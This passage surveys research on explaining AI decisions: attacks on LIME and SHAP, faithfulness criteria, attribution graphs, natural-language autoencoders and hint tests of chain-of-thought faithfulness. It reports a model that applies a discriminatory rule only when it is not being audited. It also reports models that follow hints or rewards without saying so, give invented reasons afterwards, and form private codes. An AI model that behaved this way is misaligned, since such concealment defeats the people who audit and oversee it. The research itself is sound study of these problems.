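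In 2020 Slack and co-authors built an attack on LIME and SHAP that works without perfect correlation. Both methods feed the model altered records, many of which look unlike any real person, so the researchers trained a detector to tell altered records from real ones. Their program then applied a discriminatory rule to real people and a harmless one to everything else, so the explanations described mainly the harmless rule. An auditor can defend against this particular attack by testing the model on real records, for example by comparing decisions for similar people from different groups.

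Honest users have a different problem, because the methods often disagree. When Krishna and co-authors ran several of them on the same predictions, the results often differed on which variables ranked highest and whether each counted for or against the result. The data scientists they asked had no principled way of choosing between the methods. Disagreement alone does not prove any method wrong, since the methods measure different things, as integrated gradients and Shapley values do in the example of the two ratings.

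One might hope to settle such disputes by measuring which explanation is most faithful. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that the measures disagree as well. They built a score with four yes/no variables that is 20 when all four are present. Removing one variable lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the variable. They then graded three explanations, each with a different pair of variables at the top, by three published criteria:

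| Top two variables | Error in predicting single removals (lower is better) | Score lost when only these two stay (lower is better) | Score lost when these two go (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation ranks best on each criterion. The one that perfectly predicts the effect of removing each variable on its own ranks last on the other two criteria, because variables 1 and 2 contribute almost nothing without the others, while variables 3 and 4 together contribute more than their separate effects suggest.

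Shanklin and colleagues examined eight such criteria and argue that the differences are mostly not measurement errors. A list of important variables can be read as a prediction of what changing each variable would do, a claim that the listed variables are enough for the decision, or a claim that the decision depends on them. Someone has to choose a reading before anyone can check the list, and they think the choice should depend on the explanation's purpose.

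Shanklin and colleagues try this on a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo developed for choosing the reasons to give for a credit refusal. The method uses a form of Shapley value to compare the applicant with one approved profile, then picks the largest contributions. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default (the z in the earlier formula) by 4, but only when they occur together, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method assigns 2 to each of the first two items, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either unlisted item alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed one. If the credit-use figure was a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking items by the effect of correcting each one does not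 always work either. When a penalty applies if either of two items is bad, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so both would seem harmless. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to rank items that interact, but they conclude that the approved profile should be close to the approval threshold. The bank's researchers had illustrated their method with a much stronger applicant as the approved profile.

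### How long a complete explanation has to be

An explanation that reproduced the model's behaviour completely would make it unnecessary to choose between partial criteria. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that in a complex enough setting, such an explanation of a good model cannot be short. For an input x, an output y and a completely faithful explanation e of what the model does with x, they show that

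−log Q(y|x) + L·|e| + 2 log(L·|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Q(y|x) is the probability the model assigns to the output y. If y is the output that occurs, the first term is small for a good model. |e| is the number of characters in the explanation, and L is the most bits any character needs. C(y|x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of y given x, which is the length of the shortest computer program that turns x into y. The constant c depends on the programming language and the fixed rules for interpreting explanations, but not on the model. The inequality also holds for averages over all inputs and outputs.

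A completely faithful explanation lets a computer work out Q(y|x), the probability the model gives to each output y for an input x, and so encode y in about −log Q(y|x) bits. The explanation and the code together amount to a program that produces y from x, so they cannot be much shorter than the shortest such program. Suppose the shortest program for a correct answer has 10,000 bits and the code takes 2,000. Ignoring the fixed length of the decoding program, the explanation must supply nearly 8,000 bits, or over 1,100 characters at 7 bits each, for that input alone.

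A page of text is still readable, so the theorem becomes a serious obstacle only when outputs are much more complex than this. Suzuki and Wang have in mind language and image models. The published weights of such a model are a completely faithful explanation of it but, like those of Nubank's network, are far too long for anyone to use. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that nobody can compute the complexity of real language. It is a hypothesis that real language has no short description, supported by the many years in which researchers failed to generate good text with smaller programs.

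The inequality is almost uninformative for a lender's yes-or-no decision, because a program that prints "refuse" is very short whatever the application contains, which makes the right-hand side tiny. A completely faithful explanation in this sense could just be the model's probability for that applicant, say 14%, which reproduces the behaviour perfectly without explaining it. Günther and colleagues use the same example, an explanation that repeats the score, to show that a faithful explanation need not be useful.

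The theorem also doesn't cover explanations that are only partly faithful. Suzuki and Wang leave measuring partial faithfulness and finding its limits to future work. They recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the use at hand, and designing rules for AI on the assumption that explanations will be incomplete. A lender that followed this advice would still need to decide which parts to explain and choose among conflicting criteria.

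### Models that need no separate explanation

The inequality allows a short, complete explanation when the task has a short, accurate rule. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that many high-stakes tasks have such a rule, and that people should use inherently interpretable models for them instead of explaining opaque ones. A person can read an inherently interpretable model directly, as with a scorecard, a small decision tree or a short list of if-then rules. The explanation of such a model is the rule it uses, so the explanation cannot be unfaithful.

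Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere could replace it. She also argues that, for data with meaningful columns, opaque models are often little or no more accurate than interpretable ones, although accuracy is the usual reason given for using them. One of her examples is a rule list based on age, sex and prior offences that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts. She expects such cases because many different models often fit the same data almost equally well (the Rashomon effect), and if there are enough of them, some are likely to be simple.

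The theorem about trees supports part of this, since explanations of a model become informative only when the model is simple enough. But a model can be simple enough to have informative explanations and still be far too long to read. For example, a tree with 4,096 end points counts as simple in the theorem, but few loan officers would read it.

Rudin's case is also weaker for photographs and text, where a single pixel or word means little and short rules perform badly. Even in lending, Nubank switched to a neural network for a small gain in accuracy. Its older model was opaque too, so the gain doesn't show how much accuracy a bank would lose by using an interpretable model, but the switch suggests that even a small loss would matter.

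Interpretable models also face the problem that many models can be equally good. If all applicants with steady jobs have low debt and all others have high debt, a rule that uses only the job is as accurate as one that uses only the debt. One lender would tell a refused applicant that the reason was the job, and another would say it was the debt. Both explanations would be faithful to the lender's own model, but the one the applicant receives would depend on an arbitrary choice between the two rules.

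Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, tried to extend the approach to text. Their group, Guide Labs, which includes Adebayo, who also worked on the saliency tests, built Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. To create a vocabulary for the explanations, they first had a language model tag 44 million passages with about 500 million short descriptions. Their software filtered and merged these into more than 33,000 concepts, each with a readable name and description. A concept can be a topic, such as state elections, or a style, such as sarcasm. A separate program then labelled the training text with these concepts. Steerling formed its internal features for the concepts only afterwards, when it was trained on the labelled text. Each feature is a pattern in the model's activations that corresponds to one named concept.

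In an ordinary language model, the last layer turns the network's activations into a score for each possible word. In Steerling, a module in front of that layer rebuilds the activations as a sum of three parts: the named concepts, a set of unnamed ones about three times as large, and a remainder. Because the last layer only takes weighted sums, the score for any word splits exactly:

score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

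No approximation is involved, and the developers can raise or lower a concept to change what the model writes.

To measure how much the module reduces performance, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller networks with and without it, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They report a small effect on performance that stayed fixed as computing power increased. The smallest models make this comparison less clear, because the module made up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model and only 4% in Steerling. Steerling came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The loss was clearer when the team tried removing the remainder, which would have forced every prediction through the concepts. Performance dropped so much that they kept the remainder.

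About 88% of the word scores, measured by size, came through the concepts. That figure includes unnamed concepts, so the share a person could read in words is smaller. Another language model rated how well the words most strongly tied to each named concept matched its label, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5. In a test with 72 concepts, turning a concept up directly brought more of it into the text than asking for it in the prompt did (1.07 against 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 2), but the writing was worse (0.97 against 1.59).

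A concept can also contain information that isn't reflected in its label. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that has picked up information about gender. The split would still show correctly how much that concept added to a word's score, but the label would leave out part of the reason. The strength of each concept is also the output of an ordinary network with billions of parameters. The split can show that "sports" made a word more likely, but not how the network identified the passage as being about sports.

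## Can a decision be explained by reading the model's internals?

Guide Labs built Steerling's named concepts into the model during training. Explaining an ordinary network requires working with the activations it already computes. A developer can record all of them, change any of them and run the model again, but the activations are unlabeled.

Most of this research concerns language models, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict what follows one token at a time. They alternate attention layers, which move information between token positions, with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which consist of ordinary neurons and process the information at each position.

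### Why neurons are hard to read

Labeling each neuron by what makes it active often fails because many neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025, *Circuit Tracing*). This is probably because the network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several of them. Researchers call this superposition.

Suppose a network has two neurons to represent three facts about an applicant. It can give each fact its own pair of activations:

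steady job = (1, 0)

low debt = (−0.5, 0.87)

owns home = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron responds to all three facts and the second to two of them, so neither neuron has a simple label. Multiplying each activation by the matching number in a fact's pair and adding the results can still show whether that fact holds. For an applicant with only a steady job, this gives 1 for the job and −0.5 for each of the other facts, which the network can ignore by treating negative numbers as zero. An applicant with a steady job and low debt produces activations of (0.5, 0.87), which give 0.5 for each of those facts and −1 for the third, so the correct two can still be identified. If all three facts hold, the activations cancel to zero and none of the facts can be recovered, so the arrangement works only if few of them hold at once.

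A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that looks for such directions without anyone telling it what the concepts are. It turns an activation vector h into a much longer list of internal features a, most of them zero, and then rebuilds h from that list:

a = ReLU(W₁h + b)

ĥ = W₂a

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W₁, W₂ and b to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ aᵢ, where the first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction of h and the second penalises using many internal features at once. Researchers then label each internal feature by reading the texts on which it is most active and checking which output tokens it makes more likely.

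A transcoder has the same design but predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so it can replace the layer and let researchers follow a calculation through it. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer version, in which an internal feature reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, had 30 million internal features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

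### From one prompt to a graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of how internal features led from one prompt to one output token. Ameisen and colleagues produce it in six steps:

1. They build a replacement model by swapping the MLP layers for the transcoder and leaving the attention layers alone. For an 18-layer test model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with over 80% confidence.
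2. They correct the replacement for the prompt in question. At each layer they add an error term, equal to whatever the transcoder missed, and they fix the attention patterns at the values the original model computed. The output now matches exactly.
3. They draw a node for every prompt token, active internal feature, error term and likely output. The edge from one internal feature to another is the first one's activation times a fixed weight. With the attention patterns fixed, the edges into a node add up to its input, as the terms of a credit scorecard add up to a score.
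4. They prune the graph, which can have millions of edges even for a short prompt.
5. They group internal features with similar roles by hand and name the groups.
6. They change those groups of internal features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

Pruning requires a measure of how much each node matters to the output, including through intermediate nodes. The program scales the edges into each node, ignoring signs, so that they add up to 1, and puts them in a matrix A. Multiplying A by itself gives the strength of all two-step paths, and so on, so the total influence is

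B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose an "Austin" node gets half of its input from "Texas" and a tenth directly from "Dallas", and "Texas" gets 60% of its input from "Dallas". The influence of "Dallas" on "Austin" is then 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. Nodes with little influence on the output go first. In one example, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, and the default setting cut it to 55 nodes and 0.70. Completeness here means the share of the important nodes' input that comes from nodes people can interpret.

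*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed it with "Austin". The model might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have worked out the state first. In the graph, internal features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The Texas features, together with a group for naming a capital, activated a group that makes the model more likely to output "Austin". The graph also showed a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

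To test this, the team pushed the "Dallas" group to negative values in the original model. The "Texas" group weakened, the group for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they then suppressed "Texas" and switched on the internal features for "California", which they had found using a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because the graph predicted a specific new answer.

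The same method can show a diagnosis that the model makes on the way to its answer. Lindsey and colleagues described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked the model which one other symptom to check for. It chose visual disturbances. The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy disorder, but the graph contained internal features for it. The pregnancy and the blood pressure had activated these features most strongly. When the team suppressed them, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem. An attribution for each word could have shown that the pregnancy mattered, but not that it mattered through this diagnosis. In another case, about a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath, the team could not tell whether the model had chosen to ask about chest pain because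 that symptom distinguishes between two heart conditions.

### How much the graph leaves out

By their own judgement, Lindsey and colleagues got "satisfying insight" from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for one representative graph of the 18-layer model. It scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 on a stricter measure, the share of influence that can be traced all the way back to the prompt.

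The graph sometimes leaves out the step that matters. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to pick the year the Second World War ended from three options, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because an internal feature was active on option B. The graph did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because that happened in the attention patterns, which the method takes as given. When a request to write malware was disguised by scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the prompt were error terms, so the team could not trace why the model refused.

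A graph also omits inactive internal features, although their inactivity can explain an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default but suppressed by a familiar name. Lindsey and colleagues found that this suppression helped to explain why the model credited a well-known researcher with a paper by other people. They had to compare prompts with familiar and unfamiliar names to find the mechanism.

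Labelling internal features is also difficult. Ameisen and colleagues took twelve prompts that the model completed with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. In arithmetic, they could test a feature on every possible sum, and they found that they had mislabelled several by reading examples. One they had labelled "the sum ends in 5" actually responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

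Checks by intervention are also weaker than they look. The software holds the layers it has changed at fixed values, so any effect within those layers matches the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely mostly on changes in the model's output. Across many prompts, one internal feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first. But the corrected replacement model can produce the same output as the original for a prompt and still compute it differently. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models, the results differed more with each further layer.

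### Labelling the graphs automatically

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that a trained researcher needs one to two hours to understand a graph, which makes the method too slow for explaining thousands of decisions. In 2025, Anthropic released software that produces the graphs for openly available models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*). According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have replicated and extended the work.

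In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to do the labelling. It described each internal feature from five example texts and then sorted the descriptions into named groups. They ran it on graphs of Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter Google model, for 100 questions like the one about Dallas. GPT-5 mini found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the features were present but it missed them. Suppressing the groups it found made Gemma 2 less likely to give the right answer. Labelling cost about five cents for a small graph and about 60 cents for a large one.

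This test was easy in one respect, because the researchers knew which step to look for. They also tried the method on 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, had a language model rate the resulting graphs, and read the ten rated highest, two of which were interesting. On arithmetic prompts, the labels were too coarse to show the known steps.

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) group parts of the network by what they do instead of by description. For each part, their program measures how much each prompt token contributed to the part's activation and how much the part contributed to each likely output. The program groups parts with similar profiles of these measurements, and a language model writes a description of each group. To score the description, a second language model uses it to predict the profile. On groups from the Dallas example, the automatic descriptions scored about as well as an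 expert's for inputs (0.77 against 0.78) and better for outputs (0.81 against 0.65).

ADAG also worked on ordinary neurons. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that explanations made of neurons can be about as compact as those made of sparse autoencoder features. A single neuron may be hard to label, but a group of neurons that act together on a given set of prompts can be easier to label.

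Arora and colleagues then studied a prompt that sometimes made Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, advise a user to take several leftover pills at once. The model gave harmful advice in 28% of runs. Switching off 13 neurons that responded to the word "pills" raised this to 88%, and doubling the activations of 23 neurons that responded to "ridiculous", a word in the user's complaint, raised it to 90%. Both changes also made more answers incoherent, but far too few to account for the rise.

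### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do without a list of internal features. They make two copies of the language model they want to explain. The first, the verbalizer, takes an activation vector h and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only this text z and tries to rebuild the vector. Training reduces the average of

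‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt vector. The reconstructor learns from its error in the usual way. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, as training makes it more likely to write the kind of text that led to a good rebuild.

The team measures success as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of this error to the error from always guessing the average activation. Guessing the average scores 0 and a perfect rebuild scores 1. Initial training of both copies on summaries of text passages brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

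This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early experiments without the practice stage, the text degenerated into gibberish while the score went up, so it had become something like a private code between the two copies. To check the finished system for this, the team paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The reconstructor did nearly as well on the altered text, which suggests that it relies on the ordinary meaning of the words.

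The team also used five tasks in which they knew what information an activation should contain. Accuracy rose during training for all three Claude models they tested, but sometimes only slightly. On one classification task, it rose from 83% to 86% for Claude Opus 4.6. Of the three models, Opus had the lowest variance explained, but its explanations did best on four of the five tasks. So across models, reconstructing activations more accurately doesn't guarantee more informative explanations.

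The explanations contain many false statements, which stayed about as common throughout training. In one example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the prompt contained the first line of a poem about a man grabbing a carrot, and the explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. For a passage on Korean history, the explanation got the subject right but named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were right more often than specific details, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred in the explanations for neighbouring tokens. Deleting true statements harmed the rebuild more than deleting false ones did, but the difference was too noisy to be used to check any single statement.

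A reader can catch these errors by looking at the prompt, but can't check statements about what the model was computing that way, so the team tested some of them by intervention. The explanation of the model's activation at the end of the poem's first line indicated that the model was going to rhyme with "rabbit". The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the explanation, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. They then added the difference to the model's own activation at that point. About half the time, the poem then rhymed on "mouse" or "house".

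That edit might have worked just by promoting the word "mouse". Another experiment avoids this objection. A user asked for an odd number, but hidden instructions rewarded even ones. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and applied the difference to the model, it gave odd numbers much more often. But the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

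The researchers use these explanations to form hypotheses, which they then check with other methods. In one test, a rigged calculator returned 492, but Claude Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the calculator. An attribution graph supported this, because internal features for the earlier answer outweighed those for the calculator's. Anthropic has also used the method to audit new models before release.

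The verbalizer is itself an opaque model. Nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given sentence, and the verbalizer may add plausible inferences of its own. A sparse autoencoder can add less, because it only applies a weighted sum and a threshold. The verbalizer also needs a lot of computation. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the main training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Explaining one activation takes about 500 tokens of output, so explaining every token is impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

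### Judging an internal explanation

These methods are hard to compare because each has its own measures of success. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers often report hand-picked examples and leave out simple baselines. They propose judging every explanation on five criteria.

One test of an explanation is whether its importance scores match measured effects. For attribution graphs, the rank correlation between the two is 0.72. Another test is completeness, or how much of the behaviour the explanation accounts for. One measure of this is the share of variance that a rebuilt activation fails to capture, which is 0.2 to 0.4 for the natural language autoencoders.

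Causal validity asks whether the parts that an explanation names really produce the behaviour. If M is a measure of performance, such as the probability of the right answer, then

necessity = 1 − M(without the parts) / M(original)

sufficiency = M(with only those parts) / M(original)

When Arora and colleagues switched off a "Dallas Texas" group of parts in Llama 3.1, the probability of "Austin" fell from 96.5% to 52.7%. The group's necessity on this one prompt was therefore 1 − 52.7/96.5, or about 0.45. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing such a figure with the effect of removing the same number of randomly chosen parts, and checking that the model's other behaviours remain intact.

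Necessity can mislead when a network has backup routes, for the same reason it can with the credit penalty that applied if either of two items was bad. If either of two routes alone would produce "Austin", each has a necessity of 0, even though the two together fully account for the answer. Barez and colleagues note that the parts researchers identify typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, and that a small set of parts is rarely both necessary and sufficient.

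Stability means that the explanation still holds after changes that should not matter, such as a new random seed when training the autoencoder or a rewording of the prompt. For rewordings, the survey's measure is the square of the average effect, divided by the average squared effect. If removing a group lowers the probability of the right answer by 0.4 under both of two wordings, the score is 1. If the drop is 0.4 under one wording and 0 under the other, the score is 0.04/0.08, or 0.5. An explanation that holds for only one wording may be true of that decision, but it is weak evidence of how the model handles such questions in general.

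The last criterion is whether people can use the explanation, for example whether it helps them predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. An explanation can do well on this criterion and badly on the others, because readers may find a false explanation easy to follow.

### Full understanding or useful tools

Researchers disagree about how complete an explanation needs to be. Barez and colleagues distinguish "ambitious" interpretability, which aims to explain a network's mechanisms completely, from "pragmatic" interpretability, which aims to develop tools for particular safety tasks.

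In December 2025, Neel Nanda and co-authors at Google DeepMind argued for a pragmatic approach, in which researchers pick a concrete task, measure progress on it and try the simplest method first. Their team had been disappointed by sparse autoencoders, which were worse at detecting harmful requests than a linear probe, which is just a weighted sum of activations fitted to labelled examples.

Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the ambitious aim the same month, arguing that researchers who understand a mechanism can hope to know how it will behave in untested conditions, whereas a tool tuned to a task may fail when the task changes. One route is to train networks in which almost all the weights are zero, so that each neuron has few connections to follow. In small networks like this, researchers have isolated parts that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. But according to Barez and colleagues,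 training them takes much more computing power than ordinary training, and it remains difficult to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

Lindsey and colleagues want broad methods, even without complete understanding, because a probe can only test a guess that somebody has already made about how a model works. They expect such guesses to become harder to make as models improve. They also warn that failing to find a problem using their present methods would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

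How complete an explanation must be depends on what it is meant to show. The "Texas" step in the Dallas example is well supported, even though much of the graph is missing, because changing that step changed the answer. A lender that wanted to prove its model had not used an applicant's ethnicity would need a far more complete account. If 39% of the influence on a decision came from parts nobody could interpret, ethnicity could have affected the decision through those parts.

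## Can a language model explain its own decisions?

Anyone can read what a language model writes about its own decisions, whereas tracing its activations takes a lot of work. Developers train "reasoning models" to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Users can also ask a model afterwards why it gave an answer, and read its reply.

Both kinds of text look like first-hand reports, but the model produces them as it produces any text, by predicting one token at a time. A chain of thought can affect the answer, because the model reads its own earlier tokens when it predicts the next ones. But each token also depends on a huge computation in the activations, most of which the model never writes down. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that training mainly rewards correct answers. This puts little pressure on the written steps to match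 that computation. An explanation requested afterwards cannot have influenced the answer. The model writes a reply that fits the conversation, and a plausible but false reason can fit as well as the real one.

Attribution graphs have revealed that a model's computation can differ from the explanation it gives after answering and from the reasoning it writes before answering. When Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59, the graph showed one route estimating the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. Asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes a calculation in which Claude settled on the final number first and then found steps leading to it, though it wrote the steps before the answer.

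### Adding a hint and looking for it in the reasoning

Researchers rarely know the real reason for a model's answer, so in hint experiments they supply one. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint was probably the cause, and they check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

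Miles Turpin and co-authors introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was "A". Models then chose "A" more often on new questions and justified it with reasoning that did not mention the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models used hints more often but mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases.

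Young ran a similar test on 12 models with publicly available parameters, using 498 exam-style questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of these cases. The figure ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size hardly predicted it. The kind of hint mattered more:

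| What the hint told the model | Share of changed answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

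The percentages also depend on the judge. A second procedure, which first searched for keywords and then passed unclear cases to three other language models, gave an overall rate of 83%. For the professor hint, it gave 97%, compared with Sonnet's 54%. The keyword search counted any mention of the hint, while Sonnet judged whether the answer depended on it. In a companion paper, Young (2026) argues that faithfulness, measured this way, is not an objective property of a model that a single number can capture. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit.

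Models often mention a hint in their reasoning but not in their final answer, so someone who reads only the answers would miss most of these mentions. In a rough keyword count, about 87% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 29% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

In *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* (2026), the AI safety organisation Redwood Research ran hint experiments on thirty models, up to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. All of them still switched to wrong answers because of hints, although newer Claude models did so less than older ones. Anthropic had stopped using these experiments on its newest models because it believed they no longer followed the hints often enough, which Redwood's results contradict. In every model, the reasoning was more likely to acknowledge a wrong hint than a correct one, with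 a median gap of 34 percentage points. Some models may have solved the question on the second attempt without using the correct hint. When Redwood removed questions that a model sometimes got right unaided, the gap fell to 19 points.

The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints comparatively often and rarely mentioned them. However, OpenAI, Google and (for its newest models) Anthropic release only summaries of their models' reasoning, and the summaries may have left out mentions of the hints.

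One of Redwood's examples shows how hard it can be to judge whether a model's reasoning is faithful in a single case. DeepSeek-R1 was asked about an 87-year-old woman who refused insulin, understanding that she would die without it. A piece of code in the prompt indicated that the right answer was to seek a court-appointed guardian. The model's chain of thought mentioned the code but repeatedly concluded, including in its last line, that doctors should respect her refusal. The model then answered that they should seek a guardian, citing her lack of family and the high stakes but not the code. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the reasoning faithful because the chain of thought had discussed the code, while the older Claude 3 Opus judged it unfaithful because the chain of thought had argued against relying on the code.

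### Asking for the reason afterwards

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the researchers inserted a reason into a model's chain of thought and later asked the model to explain its answer. They chose 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, for which the model's answers almost always included a particular item. The inserted sentence told the model to avoid that item and was written as if the model had produced it. Some sentences gave a mild reason, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name, while others gave an extreme one, such as hatred for humans.

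The item normally appeared in over 99% of lists. After researchers inserted a reason for omitting it into the chain of thought, it appeared in between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the kind of reason. This is good evidence that a chain of thought can affect the answer. But when the researchers asked why the item was missing, the three models gave the inserted reason in only 14–71% of cases with mild reasons and 1–18% with extreme ones. They usually gave a more respectable reason, such as wanting to include scientists whom Einstein overshadows.

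These rates may be somewhat too low. A reply counted only if it gave the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own, and the follow-up questions seem to include cases where the item was still on the list. It is also unclear how far the result applies to reasons a model came up with itself.

### Does leaving something out make an explanation unfaithful?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that hint experiments count incomplete explanations as false. A few paragraphs cannot include everything that influenced a computation with billions of parameters. Reasoning that omits the hint may still correctly describe other steps that affected the answer.

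To test this, they replaced all of the reasoning with three dots in cases where it had not mentioned the hint. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. They also found that some of the hint's influence passed through written reasoning that did not mention it. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that this could happen when a hint biases many steps slightly and the bias builds up.

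Zaman and Srivastava also had three small models answer each question many times. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned the hint was close to 90% for Google's Gemma 3, but below 50% for two Llama models. They take the rise with more attempts as a sign that single explanations were incomplete. But some rise is inevitable. If each response had a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it 81% of the time. They reply that extra attempts made little difference for other kinds of hint, so the measure does distinguish between cases. Still, a refused applicant gets only one explanation, and may not care whether the missing reason makes it false or just incomplete.

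### Predicting answers to similar questions

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help someone predict what it will do next. A model received a short description of a case, gave a yes-or-no answer and explained it. A second language model then tried to predict the first model's answer to a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The two cases differed in at most two input variables. The cases came from data on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, employees leaving their jobs, bank marketing and moral dilemmas.

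The researchers measured the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 30%, because accuracy has risen by 9 of the 30 percentage points available. The tests covered 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases, with results averaged over five predictors. Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. Accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. The average gain was 43% on the diabetes data but 6% on the moral dilemmas.

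The explanations might have helped only because any sensible explanation of an answer would. To test this, the team replaced each explanation with one by another company's model that had given the same answer. This reduced the gain, which had been 30–36%, by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The models therefore probably have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack, but it accounts for only about a tenth of the gain. Another model could supply the information behind most of the gain by working out a plausible reason for the answer.

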